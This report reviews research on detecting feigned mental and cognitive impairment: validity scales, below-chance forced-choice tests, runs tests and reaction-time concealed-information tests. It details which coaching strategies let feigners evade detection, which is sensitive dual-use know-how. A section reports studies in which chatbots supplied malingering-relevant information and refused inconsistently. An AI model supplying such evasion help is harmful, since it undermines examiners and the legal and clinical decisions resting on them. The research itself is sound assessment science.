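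The disorder that respondents feign may explain part of the difference. The SIMS has subscales for mood, psychosis, memory loss, neurological impairment and low intelligence. Someone who feigns depression has no reason to report hallucinations and may find such items suspicious. Complaints on several subscales are plausible for someone who feigns brain damage.

### Memory tests

Memory validity tests rely mostly on the floor effect. If the previous section's prediction is right, explaining how these tests work should help feigners much more than describing brain injury to them.

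The experiment by Rüsseler and colleagues supports this. Their main test was a computerised picture-recognition task with 100 two-choice trials, and they set the cutoffs from the results of 33 inpatients with head injuries, most of them severe. At a specificity of 73%, the test caught 88% of the simulators who had received either no information or only a description of the symptoms. It caught 68% of those who had also received advice on how to approach the tests. At a specificity of 90%, the rates were 63% and 42%. (These cutoffs are far above the score that guessing would produce. Scores below chance raise different questions, which the next section takes up.)

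These simulators gave up much less apparent impairment to evade detection than the trained group in the SIMS experiment did. On an ordinary word-learning test, healthy people who did their best recalled an average of 59 words over five attempts, while the patients recalled 47.5 and the simulators with test advice 49.4. Half an hour later, the patients remembered 8.8 words and these simulators 8.1. As a group, they looked about as forgetful as people with serious head injuries, while more of them passed the validity test.

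The difference probably depends on whether the same responses both support the claim and are used to detect feigning. On the SIMS, some complaints that support a claim of depression also raise the validity score, so a cautious feigner who reports fewer of them lowers the score but also weakens the claim. A memory examination usually has separate tasks for measuring memory and checking effort, so a feigner who can tell them apart can do well on the effort tasks and badly on the memory tasks.

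Jelicic and colleagues found that detection coaching had a smaller effect on the TOMM. Respondents failed the test if they scored below the cutoff on either of two parts. The TOMM detected 97% of the simulators who had symptom information and a warning, and 87% of those who also had the explanation. Both groups knew that at least one test would check for feigning, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the explanation. Jelicic and colleagues describe the explanation as somewhat superficial. They also cite an earlier study in which the TOMM detected 93% of people coached on symptoms and 96% of people coached about the tests.

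Simulators found it harder to pass several tests than to pass one. Only two of the thirty who received the fuller coaching passed the SIMS and both parts of the TOMM. The honest group were all healthy people, and all of them passed, so the experiment cannot show how many patients would fail at least one of these three measures.

The evidence also conflicts on which kind of coaching reduces detection more. Boskovic and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of neurocognitive testing, by Crişan and colleagues, in which symptom coaching reduced detection more than coaching about the tests did. This contradicts both Rüsseler and colleagues and the pattern on the MMPI-2. Inconsistent labels may partly explain the conflict. For example, the "symptom-coached" group in the experiment by Jelicic and colleagues had also received a warning, which is a form of detection coaching.

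### Clinicians and other knowledgeable feigners

Students who read a page about a disorder know far less than the people who treat it. In *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, Fuermaier, Tucha and colleagues (2016) asked 17 psychologists and psychiatrists with experience of adult ADHD to feign the disorder on a new test, and all 17 failed it. People taking the test look for simple shapes hidden in complex figures. This appears to demand great concentration, but adults with ADHD do it about as well as healthy people.

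None of them knew the test or its principle, and their knowledge of the disorder may have led them to expect a poor performance that real patients do not produce. The sample was also small. Even if one expert in seven could pass, a group of 17 would contain no successful feigner about 7% of the time.

In the main part of the study, 210 students feigned ADHD, and the researchers chose a cutoff that left 90% of 51 real patients unflagged. This cutoff flagged 86% of students given no information, 87% of those who had read the diagnostic criteria, and 91% of those who knew how an ADHD assessment proceeds and how patients tend to behave during one. The paper calls this last condition "test coaching", but it did not include an explanation of validity checks, so by this report's definitions it is closer to symptom coaching.

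The two informed groups made slightly more mistakes than the uninformed one, about 19 in 96 items compared with 16. The patients made about five. Similarly, symptom information raised the detection rate in the SIMS experiment, and in Rüsseler and colleagues' study, simulators who had read about brain injury scored a little lower on the picture task than those who had not. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that a list of symptoms gives feigners more to act out but no guidance on when to stop.

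Edmundson, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD*, likewise found that symptom coaching did not significantly help students feign ADHD on a battery of questionnaires and performance tests. Ordinary diagnostic measures, however, lack this resistance, which is specific to validity tests. Fuermaier and colleagues cite a series of studies in which most people who feigned ADHD obtained believable results on standard rating scales and neuropsychological tests.

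Respondents can also learn by watching genuine patients. Boskovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which actors watched videos of people talking about traumatic experiences, then feigned PTSD on the Self-Report Symptom Inventory, a questionnaire that mixes genuine symptoms with invented ones. The inventory detected 89% of them. The actors would have learned from the videos how traumatised people talk, but not how they answer questions about symptoms that nobody in the videos mentioned.

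The coaching experiments show little about how well someone would do if he had had the disorder and could copy his own earlier answers, as the accident claimant might. Jelicic and colleagues, Fuermaier and colleagues, and Edmundson and colleagues all used simulators without a psychiatric history. The students in the SIMS experiment had to imagine having partly recovered from an illness, while a real claimant who had done so would only have to recall it.

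### Help from the internet and chatbots

Most claimants who prepare for an examination probably start by searching online. Boskovic and colleagues tested whether this helps feigners avoid detection in a study of 193 psychology students, each of whom completed one of three symptom validity tests. All the students who feigned depression received a description of the symptoms and a warning not to overdo it, and half of them also had to open two websites about depression. On the SIMS, the detection rate was 88% without the websites and 78% with them. On the Inventory of Problems-29, a newer and much shorter questionnaire, it was 86% without them and 88% with them. The two feigning groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three tests, but with only 16 to 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

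Chatbots can offer more than a web page because users can ask follow-up questions and rehearse an interview. In *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, Gershan, Schoenfeld and Grabb (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen questions about mental illness, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each. Three forensic psychiatrists rated the 75 answers. In 80% of their ratings they judged the answer accurate, in 14% partly accurate and in 6% inaccurate. They agreed most closely on answers about which psychotic symptoms are typical or atypical.

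Knowing which complaints are unusual among patients is the kind of knowledge most relevant to feigning. The coaching experiments suggest that a longer list of symptoms helps a feigner little. But learning which complaints are unusual gives him a rough idea of how often patients endorse each item, and rare-symptom scales depend on feigners not knowing this.

The chatbot could describe single symptoms of schizophrenia accurately but was worse at combining them. The patients it portrayed in imaginary interviews were more self-aware than real patients with such severe symptoms are likely to be. It refused some requests for help with feigning, but not consistently. Gershan and colleagues tested the model in February 2024, when it was already weaker than the paid alternatives, and current models are far more capable. Their study measured the quality of the information but did not test whether people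 who used it could deceive an examiner.

Lavigne, Rios and Davis (2024), in *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?*, rated chatbots' answers to questions about performance validity tests and judged some a moderate or high threat to the tests' security. Later chatbot versions objected more strongly to helping with feigning, but the researchers still thought chatbots might be a greater threat than search engines, because chatbots are easy to question and produce so much material.

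### What the simulators did not have

In most of these experiments, the simulators had little to gain or lose. The Spanish students could earn an extra point on a course grade, Jelicic and colleagues offered course credit or about eight dollars, and Fuermaier and colleagues promised a tablet computer to the best feigner. A claimant, by contrast, may have a year's salary at stake and months to prepare. However, Jelicic and colleagues point out that university students are better educated than many people in legal cases and may therefore be better at feigning. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

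The simulators' limited knowledge is a more serious problem for predicting how the scales would perform against a fully informed respondent. None of the experiments described here reports giving simulators the item rates or telling them which items count towards a validity score. Simulators who received detection coaching were told the principle of the tests but had to guess how it applied to each question. The detection rates of 58% on the SIMS and 42% on the picture task therefore apply to the third of the five levels of knowledge. For the fourth level, the best guide is the previous section's calculation, in which a rare-symptom scale caught almost none of the feigners who knew the item rates.

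Seeing the questions in advance is not enough to teach respondents how often genuine patients report symptoms. In *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, McMahon, Craig and Cameron (2025) had 40 uninjured volunteers answer the same pain and stress questionnaires four times by telephone under different names, twice honestly and twice feigning a work injury. The feigned scores were much the same both times, and higher than those of 40 workers with real injuries. The volunteers received no coaching, so they could not learn from repetition that they were overdoing it.

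### The case for secrecy and its limits

Psychologists try to keep test materials away from people who may have to take the tests. The American Board of Professional Psychology (ABPP) argues in *Protecting test secure information* that if examinees have seen the materials beforehand, examiners can no longer assume that the results are reliable and valid, and may draw the wrong conclusions. The coaching experiments support a version of this argument. The scales keep much of their power when feigners know the principle, apparently because the feigners don't know the details. Publishing the scoring key of a rare-symptom scale would give them those details.

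Secrecy protects the rest of the test much less. In the SIMS experiment, the warning not to exaggerate helped simulators about as much as detailed training did, and nobody can keep such obvious advice secret. More specific information also leaks. Boskovic and colleagues cite research, published long before chatbots, in which 8 to 26% of the websites examined posed a moderate or high threat to the validity of test scores. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest claimant to challenge a result, because he and his lawyer may be unable to examine the questions behind it.

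Examiners also usually can't tell whether a respondent has been informed, and this uncertainty affects the interpretation of a pass more than that of a failure. The following figures use the higher SIMS cutoff and again assume that one claimant in five is feigning. If the feigners are naive, a failure raises the probability of feigning from 20% to 65%, and a pass lowers it to 6%. If they have all had the training, a failure still raises it to 58%, but a pass lowers it only to 11%. If they knew the item rates and answered accordingly, a pass would leave the probability at about 20%.

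A high score is therefore still useful evidence even when coaching is common, although, as usual, it may be a false positive. When the score is normal but the examiner has other reasons to suspect feigning, she needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Aparcero and colleagues recommend the clinical interview and collateral sources, such as records and people who know the claimant.

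## Does a forced-choice test work on someone who knows its logic?

When someone claims complete memory loss, an examiner can calculate the distribution of genuine scores from chance alone, so there is no need to study how patients answer and no risk of misjudging the distribution. Suppose the accident claimant says he remembers nothing of the week he spent in hospital after the collision. The examiner takes twenty facts about that week from the records and asks about each one with two possible answers, such as whether his bed stood by the window or the door. Pure guessing would give him about ten right, so a score of three would suggest that he knew many of the answers and avoided them.

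Denney (2008), in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings*, traces forced-choice testing to studies of "hysterical" blindness in the 1960s. In 1975 the psychologist Loren Pankratz and two colleagues applied it to claims of deafness. In such a test, the examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks each time whether there was one. Pankratz soon extended the method to memory complaints, and later called a score below chance a possible "smoking gun of intent". In the 1990s other psychologists tested a defendant who claimed to have forgotten a crime, using questions they wrote from the investigative records. He scored below chance, and they concluded that he was feigning.

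### The binomial calculation

When both answers to each of *n* questions are equally plausible, a guesser is equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of right and wrong answers. His chance of getting *k* or fewer right is

P(X ≤ k) = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* right. With 20 questions there are 1,048,576 sequences, and 21,700 of them contain five or fewer right answers, which is 2.1%. For six or fewer, the figure is 5.8%. An examiner who wants to flag at most 5% of genuine respondents must therefore set the cutoff at five.

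Lower scores are much stronger evidence, because a guesser gets two or fewer right only 0.02% of the time. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. He was asked repeatedly which of two sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time. As Denney points out, a score far below chance demonstrates as much ability as one equally far above it, so the suspect must have been able to add up the coins.

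A longer test detects feigning better only if the feigner favours the wrong answers. Someone who chooses them 70% of the time falls below the cutoff on 42% of 20-question tests and 99% of 100-question tests. A feigner who picks answers at random, and so gets half of them wrong on average, falls below it as often as a genuine guesser, however long the test is.

More answer options make a below-chance score harder to establish. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives the range of scores that guessing is likely to produce with two to ten options. With four options and 20 questions, a guesser averages five right, and only a score of one or zero, which a guesser would get 2.4% of the time, is improbable enough to count as below chance. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, which a later section covers.

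The calculation assumes that both answers are equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the truth. Denney had to write questions about a man who had dressed as a woman to rob a bank, which few people would guess. If the true answers are generally the less plausible ones, an honest person with amnesia will score below chance. Unequal plausibility does less harm if the true answer is the more plausible one on some questions and the less plausible one on others. Suppose that a guesser has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten questions and a 10% chance on each of another ten. He still averages ten out of twenty, but his total varies less than it would if he tossed a coin, so he is less likely to fall below the cutoff.

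### What a below-chance score proves

The score shows that the person has the knowledge or ability he denies having. Whether it also shows intent to deceive is disputed. Denney reports two objections by the neuropsychologist Kyle Boone. The first is that the method was originally used to identify conversion disorder, in which people lose a function for psychological reasons without meaning to deceive. The second is that some patients with severe impairments and nothing to gain have scored significantly below chance.

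Denney replies to the second objection that a 5% cutoff will flag one in twenty people who have no ability at all. A stricter cutoff would spare most of them. In *Response strategies of instructed malingerers during forced choice testing*, Orthey (2019) argues that the usual 5% cutoff is not the best compromise in tests for concealed crime knowledge, and that a stricter one would greatly reduce false positives. No cutoff answers the first objection, because someone who avoids the right answers unconsciously would get the same score as someone who avoids them on purpose. Most neuropsychologists treat a clearly below-chance score from a person in litigation as evidence of intent, but they rely on the circumstances as well as the score.

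Below-chance scores are fairly common among criminal defendants. Denney cites an estimate that a quarter of those who claim amnesia score below chance. Denney also cites a review of 105 defendants with questionable cognitive abilities, 22% of whom met the criteria for definite malingering, which require a below-chance score.

### What happens when feigners know

Many feigners evidently do not work out in time that too many wrong answers look suspicious, though this would seem easy to do. *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* tested whether feigners would work this out, using 20 students who committed a mock crime and then feigned amnesia for it. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2018), in *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing*, cite five laboratory studies in which the test caught 40 to 65% of people concealing knowledge, at a specificity of about 95%.

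Explaining the test to respondents removes most of its sensitivity. Verschuere, Meijer and Crombez (2008), in *Symptom Validity Testing for the detection of simulated amnesia*, asked people to feign complete amnesia and questioned them about their own identity. The test detected 58% of the 19 uncoached participants and none of the 19 coached not to score below chance.

Orthey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 104 students in virtual reality. Half, the "guilty" group, searched a terrorist's apartment for clues, and the other half looked around a different apartment as estate agents. All of them then had to convince the police that they had never been in the terrorist's home. Half of each group first received advice, supposedly from a lawyer, that explained how the test identifies liars. The test had 20 questions with pictures as answers, and the guilty participants later remembered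 95% of the correct answers. At the conventional cutoff, the test caught 48% of the uncoached guilty participants and two of the 26 coached ones (7.7%). The AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.53 with coaching.

The same researchers had already proposed an explanation for these rates in *Strategy and Misdirection in Forced Choice Memory Performance Testing in Deception Detection* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2017). They drew on cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players in a game by how many steps of their opponents' reasoning they anticipate, and treated the test as the opponent. After the virtual-reality experiment, participants described what they had tried to do, and two raters sorted the descriptions into levels.

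| Level | What the guilty respondent expects | What he does | Uncoached | Coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the instructions | Picks the right answers | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | The examiner will look for right answers | Avoids them | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | The examiner will look for avoidance | Aims for a chance score | 13 | 26 |

The below-chance cutoff caught 90% of the uncoached participants at level 1 and 23% of those at level 2. Even without coaching, about half of the guilty participants aimed for a chance score, though some failed to reach one. Orthey and colleagues suggest that those who failed changed strategy too late in the test to make up for their earlier wrong answers. The coached participants could aim for a chance score from the first question. They didn't need to know how patients or innocent people answer, because the target is to get half the questions right.

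Coaching affects innocent people differently. They may also try to appear random or avoid the answers they think are true, but they don't know which answers are true.

Coaching makes both a pass and a failure less informative. Assume, as in earlier sections, that one respondent in five is feigning, and that the test flags 5% of genuine respondents. If none of the feigners were coached and the test catches 48% of them, a failure raises the probability of feigning from 20% to 71%, and a pass lowers it to 12%. If all of them were coached, a failure raises it only to 28%, and a pass barely changes it. Most failures then come from genuine respondents who guessed and were unlucky. A score of two out of twenty would still point strongly to a feigner, presumably an uncoached one.

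An examiner could try to influence what respondents believe about the test. In the 2017 experiment, Orthey and colleagues made the test look like a polygraph examination to half of the participants, which produced new strategies and behaviour. This defence is unreliable because it works only until respondents learn what the test really is. Examiners could instead look for signs that people who score at chance are deliberately mixing right and wrong answers.

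### Switching between right and wrong answers

When people try to invent a random sequence of two options, they usually switch between them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. Someone who deliberately mixes right and wrong answers may therefore switch too often, even when their total score is exactly what guessing would produce. Psychologists can check for this with a runs test, where a run is an unbroken series of answers of the same kind.

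The earliest attempts to identify feigners by their switching mostly failed. According to Orthey and colleagues, Verschuere and colleagues identified only 21% of coached liars this way. *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* describes a 25-question test in which the method identified none of the participants who had tried to answer randomly.

These tests were too short. A test with 20 questions has only 19 places where the respondent can switch. A guesser will switch at 14 or more of them 3.2% of the time. Someone who switches at a steady rate of 60% will reach 14 only 16% of the time, so an examiner using this cutoff would miss five out of six such people. To catch 80% of them while flagging 5% of guessers, the examiner would need about 150 places to switch, which takes about 150 questions, and few crimes involve that many facts that only the culprit would remember.

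Orthey and colleagues found a way to enlarge the difference without lengthening the test. The right answer usually appears on the left or the right at random, but they made it change sides on every question. A respondent who chose the same side twice in a row would then get one answer right and the other wrong, and one who changed sides would get both right or both wrong. From one question to the next, a respondent therefore changed either the side he chose or whether he was right, but never both.

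Innocent respondents see only the sides. If they switch sides 60% of the time, they switch between right and wrong answers 40% of the time. A guilty respondent who focuses on mixing right and wrong answers will switch between them 60% of the time, so he will choose the same side suspiciously often. He can produce a sequence that looks random or a score at chance level, but has trouble doing both. The gap between the groups' switching rates grows from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the number of transitions needed to tell them apart falls from about 150 to 37. On 20 questions, a cutoff that flags 3.5% of innocent respondents should catch 49% of guilty ones.

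The results were weaker than this calculation. Among coached participants, the number of switches separated the guilty from the innocent with an AUC of 0.69 (95% CI 0.55 to 0.84). The best cutoff caught 35% of the guilty (nine of 26) at a specificity of 96% (one of 26 innocent participants flagged). Orthey and colleagues also warn that the accuracy may be inflated because they set the cutoffs from the same innocent participants on whom they then measured specificity.

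The two groups' averages suggest that the test did not work quite as its designers intended. The coached guilty participants switched between right and wrong answers about half the time, not 60% of the time. The innocent participants switched less than half the time because they tended to change sides, so most of the difference between the groups came from the innocent participants' habits. A guilty respondent could therefore mix right and wrong answers perfectly and still stand out from innocent ones.

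Innocent respondents' tendency to switch sides also makes the original below-chance test flag more of them than the binomial formula predicts. When the right answer switches sides every time, an innocent person who also switches every time will get all twenty right or all twenty wrong. Few people are so regular, but if innocent respondents switch 60% of the time, their totals vary more than they would with random guessing, and the share who get five or fewer right rises from 2.1% to about 5%. In the experiment, the conventional cutoff flagged two of the 26 uncoached innocent participants.

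An examiner who does not know whether a respondent was coached needs both measures. The runs test alone did worse than guessing on uncoached participants (AUC 0.26), because people who consistently avoid the right answers rarely switch between right and wrong ones. Orthey and colleagues therefore applied the below-chance cutoff first, then the runs test to those it did not flag. This caught 42% of coached guilty participants at 96% specificity, and 56% of uncoached ones at 85% specificity.

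One objection is that a lawyer who can explain the first rule can also explain the second. Orthey and colleagues reply that the second rule is useful even without coaching, because some uncoached people also aim for chance, and that attending to several rules at once is difficult. The first point is sound. The second is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the coached participants had heard about only one rule. No such rule can expose a respondent who manages to ignore what he knows, but *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* points out that random guessing may be very hard for someone who knows the true answers.

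### Longer tests and misleading difficulty

An examiner testing eyesight or hearing can repeat trials as often as she likes. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) asked students to feign red-green colour blindness on 100 trials. Each trial showed a red square and a green square, and the students had to pick the green one. The analysis included only the 73 students who said they had mixed right and wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 colour-blind respondents who guessed on every trial.

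On the plain version of the test, switching separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.69, the same as in the redesigned 20-question test. If every feigner had switched at a steady 60%, the AUC would have been about 0.92. Either many of the students imitated chance better than the 60% figure implies, or their habits changed during the test. Accuracy was highest at 50 to 70 trials and then declined, so adding trials will not necessarily improve it.

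In the other version, the squares varied from fully opaque to almost transparent. This makes no difference to someone who cannot tell the colours apart, but a feigner may think that a colour-blind person would do better on the more opaque squares, or may let opacity affect his answers in some other way. The researchers measured the correlation between opacity and right answers for each student. It separated feigners from simulated guessers with an AUC of 0.70, and was statistically significant for 28% of the feigners, compared with 5% of the guessers. Of the ten feigners with a significant correlation, six had done better on the more opaque squares and four had done worse. Switching no longer distinguished the groups reliably (AUC 0.58), perhaps because the students were thinking about opacity instead.

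The simulation is fair only if genuine respondents guess. Pure red and pure green on a screen differ in brightness as well as colour, and many people with red-green colour blindness could probably tell them apart by brightness. The results therefore apply to an idealised impairment, in which the person can only guess. Also, nobody told the students that clearness was irrelevant, and a feigner who knew this could try to disregard it.

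Tests of memory for a single event still have too few facts to ask about. *How to detect concealed crime knowledge in situations with little information* (2022) describes a way to use the same fact in several questions, each with a new pair of answers. The resulting test was longer but less accurate than a traditional one (AUC 0.69 against 0.86). In a second experiment, the new version reached an AUC of 0.81, or 0.91 when combined with a physiological test, a type described in the next section.

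Testers can also make the imitation harder to carry out. Orthey, Palena and colleagues (2019, *Effects of time pressure on strategy selection and strategy execution*) gave a forced-choice test to 120 people with and without knowledge of a mock crime, some of them under time pressure. The pressure did not change which strategies people chose, but it made those who tried to produce a random pattern less successful. In a related experiment on a memory validity test, Omer and Braw (2022, *The Effects of Cognitive Load on Strategy Utilization*) found that feigners under extra mental load used fewer strategies, and more intuitive ones. The results differ on whether load affects the choice of strategy, perhaps because the experiments used different tests and different kinds of load. The effect on execution matters more for an informed respondent, who learns the right strategy from an explanation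 of the test but gets no extra time to apply it.

### The performance curve

Most claimants report poor memory rather than total memory loss, so they should score above chance. The examiner can then look at which questions they get wrong. A feigner may have a believable total score but a performance curve that declines too little from the easy items to the hard ones.

Orthey and colleagues describe an early study in which people had to identify relationships among abstract figures on 100 trials. The items ranged from ones that impaired patients can solve to ones that healthy people can only guess at. Feigners scored below chance on the easy items but moved towards chance on the hard ones, because they could not deliberately avoid the right answer when they did not know it.

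Feigners may notice the increasing difficulty and still fail to act on it. Omer and Braw (2021), in *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*, had 77 healthy students memorise sets of four, six or eight patterns and then pick each pattern out of a pair. Half of the students feigned the effects of a concussion. The honest students were less accurate with the larger sets. The feigners' accuracy hardly changed, although they also rated the larger sets as harder. Omer and Braw suggest that the feigners' accuracy was already so low on the smallest sets that it could not fall much further. In their first experiment, feigners averaged 53% right, close to chance. Because the comparison group was healthy, the experiment does not show how patients' accuracy would change with set size.

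The best-known test of this kind is the Validity Indicator Profile. *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile* (Frederick and Crosby, 2000) describes its 100 nonverbal problems and 78 word definitions, each with two possible answers. In *Performance Curve Classification of Invalid Responding on the Validity Indicator Profile*, Frederick, Crosby and Wynkoop (2000) classify respondents by both effort and motivation. Someone who tries hard to fail is classified differently from someone who answers without reading the questions or who wants to do well but is careless. Denney cites a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 86% for the nonverbal part, and 67% and 83% for the verbal part.

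The VIP's specificity is much lower for people with intellectual disabilities. Denney reports that 32 of 40 such people, none of them in litigation, produced invalid results on the nonverbal part. The publisher's figures, *Use of VIP test for persons with mental retardation*, show that they averaged 57 out of 100, compared with 51 for random answers and 64 for a group of coached healthy people. A person who finds the items too hard from the start guesses at nearly all of them, so his curve is flat. The manual therefore advises against using the test with people who have a documented history of intellectual disability.

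To fake a performance curve, a respondent needs to know that accuracy should fall as items get harder, which items patients find hard, and roughly where someone with the impairment he claims would begin to fail. The first takes one sentence to explain. He can judge much of the second himself if the items that are hard for him are also hard for patients. The starting point and steepness of the decline are less obvious, because they depend on how patients with that condition perform. He also has to keep track of his mistakes during the test.

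Knowing only the principle can make a feigner easier to catch, because on some tests the items that look harder aren't. In the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, which Denney describes, people see a five-digit number and then pick it out from a pair. The two numbers look alike on the "difficult" items, but neurological patients with no claim for compensation do about as well on these as on the easy ones. In one group of six patients with severe memory disorders, everyone got at least 22 of the 24 difficult items right. A feigner who had learned that errors should rise with difficulty would make his errors on these items. To avoid this, he would have to know whether patients actually find them harder, and he can't tell that from how hard they look to him. *The validity of the letter memory test* examined a score based on differences in apparent difficulty in another memory test, and found it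 relatively robust to coaching.

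## Can speed limits and involuntary responses expose an informed respondent?

A respondent may know the right response and still be unable to give it in time. An accident claimant who says he has forgotten his week in hospital may know that he should react to the name of his ward as he would to any other name. But if he recognises it, that may slow his answer, make him sweat or change the electrical activity of his brain. The Concealed Information Test (CIT), which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, looks for such reactions. The examiner presents a true detail, called the probe, among several equally plausible false ones, called irrelevant items. Someone who knows nothing about the matter has no reason to react differently to the probe. Japanese police conduct about 5,000 of these tests a year, according to *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with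 famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023).

A positive result shows that the claimant recognizes a detail, but not how they learned it. For example, they might have seen the name of the ward on a bill.

### Reaction times with and without a deadline

Older versions of the CIT record physiological responses such as skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The reaction-time version needs only a computer. The respondent first memorises a few items, called targets. He then sees items one at a time and presses one key for targets and another for everything else. An innocent person can go by familiarity, because only the targets are familiar. A guilty person also recognises the probes, but has to answer them with the key he uses for unfamiliar items. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) describes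 this conflict as the usual explanation for why denying a recognised item takes longer than denying an unfamiliar one.

The score is a difference between two response times, so a faker can try to reduce it by answering the probes faster, which is hard, or the irrelevant items more slowly, which is easy if he has time. *Guilty on the Go* (Sprengholz, Schreckenbach and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which countermeasures directed at the irrelevant items cut the test's accuracy from 91% to 45%.

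Suchotzki, Verschuere and Gamer (2021), in *How Vulnerable is the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test to Faking?*, tested whether a response deadline would prevent faking. In their first experiment, with 83 participants and no deadline, instructions on faking cut the AUC from 0.97 to 0.68. If scores follow bell curves and specificity is 90%, sensitivity fell from about 92% to 27%. In the second experiment, 54 participants had to answer each item within 800 milliseconds (ms), and the faking instructions made no measurable difference. The effect of faking was *d* = 1.06 without the deadline and −0.25 with it. The negative value means the fakers looked, if anything, slightly more guilty than guilty participants without those instructions.

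The second experiment was weak evidence by itself. The researchers excluded 35 participants, and only eight of the guilty participants in the analysis had received the faking instructions. With eight people in one group, the 95% confidence interval around *d* extends at least 0.7 on each side, so the result could not exclude a moderate benefit from faking. Only about a third of the guilty participants said they had applied the strategy. The others may have tried and failed because of the deadline, as intended, or they may never have tried, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about determined fakers.

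A third experiment tested both conditions in one design and produced the same pattern, with an effect of 1.08 without the deadline and −0.56 with it. This makes it much less likely that the second result was due to the particular people who took part. But all three experiments tested people who had received instructions, and a suspect with months to prepare might do better.

Practice at the test itself does not seem to change how accurately it classifies people (Lukács and Matsuda, 2025, *No practice effect on the classification accuracy*). How respondents approach the task does not seem to matter much either. Lubczyk, Lukács and Ansorge (2022), in *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test*, found no significant difference between telling people to favour speed and telling them to favour accuracy. But neither study trained people to fake.

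### Why a deadline protects one test and not another

The autobiographical Implicit Association Test (aIAT) also uses reaction times to find out what a person remembers, but guilty participants could still fake it even when they had to answer by a deadline. People use two keys to sort sentences. Some sentences are plainly true or false, and others give an incriminating or an innocent version of the event in question. True sentences share a key with the incriminating version in one block of trials and with the innocent version in another. People tend to answer faster when true sentences share a key with the version that really happened.

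The difference probably depends on when the faker has to decide. In the aIAT, each pairing lasts for a whole block, so he knows in advance which block should be slower and can settle into one pace. In the CIT, probes and irrelevant items arrive in an unpredictable order. Suppose he denies irrelevant items in 500 ms and probes in 550 ms. He could add 50 ms to every irrelevant item and still finish 250 ms before the deadline. But he first has to identify the item and remember to delay it, then hold back by about the right amount, all before the response is due. Time pressure had a similar effect in the forced-choice experiment by Orthey and colleagues.

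A faker can avoid deciding under time pressure by choosing his answers beforehand. Sprengholz and colleagues argue that a guilty person who expects a certain probe can prepare an innocent-looking response, which comes to mind automatically when the probe appears. This would speed up his denials, and a deadline doesn't hinder responses that are already fast.

Researchers designed a test to detect prepared responses. In their first experiment, 58 students hacked a simulated university server and then read a press release that revealed half of the details. Each trial showed a question about the crime, followed by a possible answer. The students had to press a key to hold back any answer that the press release had not revealed. If a student had prepared a response to a probe, a question on the same subject should have activated it, while an unrelated question should not have.

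The students were slower to respond to probes than to irrelevant items, as in the ordinary CIT. They also made errors on 2.6% of probes after unrelated questions but on only 0.6% after matching ones, which fits the idea of prepared responses. However, each student saw only about six probes after an unrelated question, so the 2.6% is about nine errors in the whole experiment. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the first such trial of each type for each student. A second experiment included innocent participants. Across both experiments, with 138 people in all, the paper reports evidence of both effects. It remains unclear whether a faker who knew about the second check could evade it too.

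The University of Marburg group that studied deadlines has since announced, in *Does the reaction time-based concealed information test also work for criminals?* (2024), that the ordinary reaction-time test worked very well in a forensic sample. This answers the worry that the test works only on students, but the study did not test faking.

### Feigned slowness

Deadlines are of little use when a person claims to be slow, because a patient with a real brain injury may miss them too. The examiner can instead check whether the person is slower than patients with real injuries.

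In *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) used a simple reaction-time task in which people click a mouse as soon as they see a bull's-eye on the left or right of a screen, 100 times. Forty-eight healthy volunteers did their best in three weekly sessions. In a fourth, they feigned the effects of a head injury from a car accident, after being warned to be realistic and given a list of symptoms that included slow reactions. Their average reaction time rose from about 230 ms to 453 ms.

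The researchers expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for people of the same age and computer experience. A cutoff of 3 flagged 83% of the simulators and none of the healthy people who were doing their best (100% specificity). But it also flagged one of the four patients with severe brain injuries, whose accuracy was high and who showed no sign of feigning on other tests. Woods and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives a better idea of the risk of such errors. In that study, a cutoff of 465 ms flagged 80% of simulators, but also 7% of patients with mild injuries and 13% of those with severe ones.

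Woods and colleagues warn that little is known about how well validity tests detect "expert" malingerers, who know the test and its scoring. They argue that their own test would catch even these people. An average person would have to slow down by at least 45 ms to look impaired, but by less than 84 ms to avoid the cutoff. This window of about 40 ms is narrower than the trial-to-trial standard deviation of an ordinary person's reaction times, which is 53 ms. The window also depends on the person's true speed. A fast person may need to add 90 ms to look impaired, whereas a slow one could be caught after adding 50 ms.

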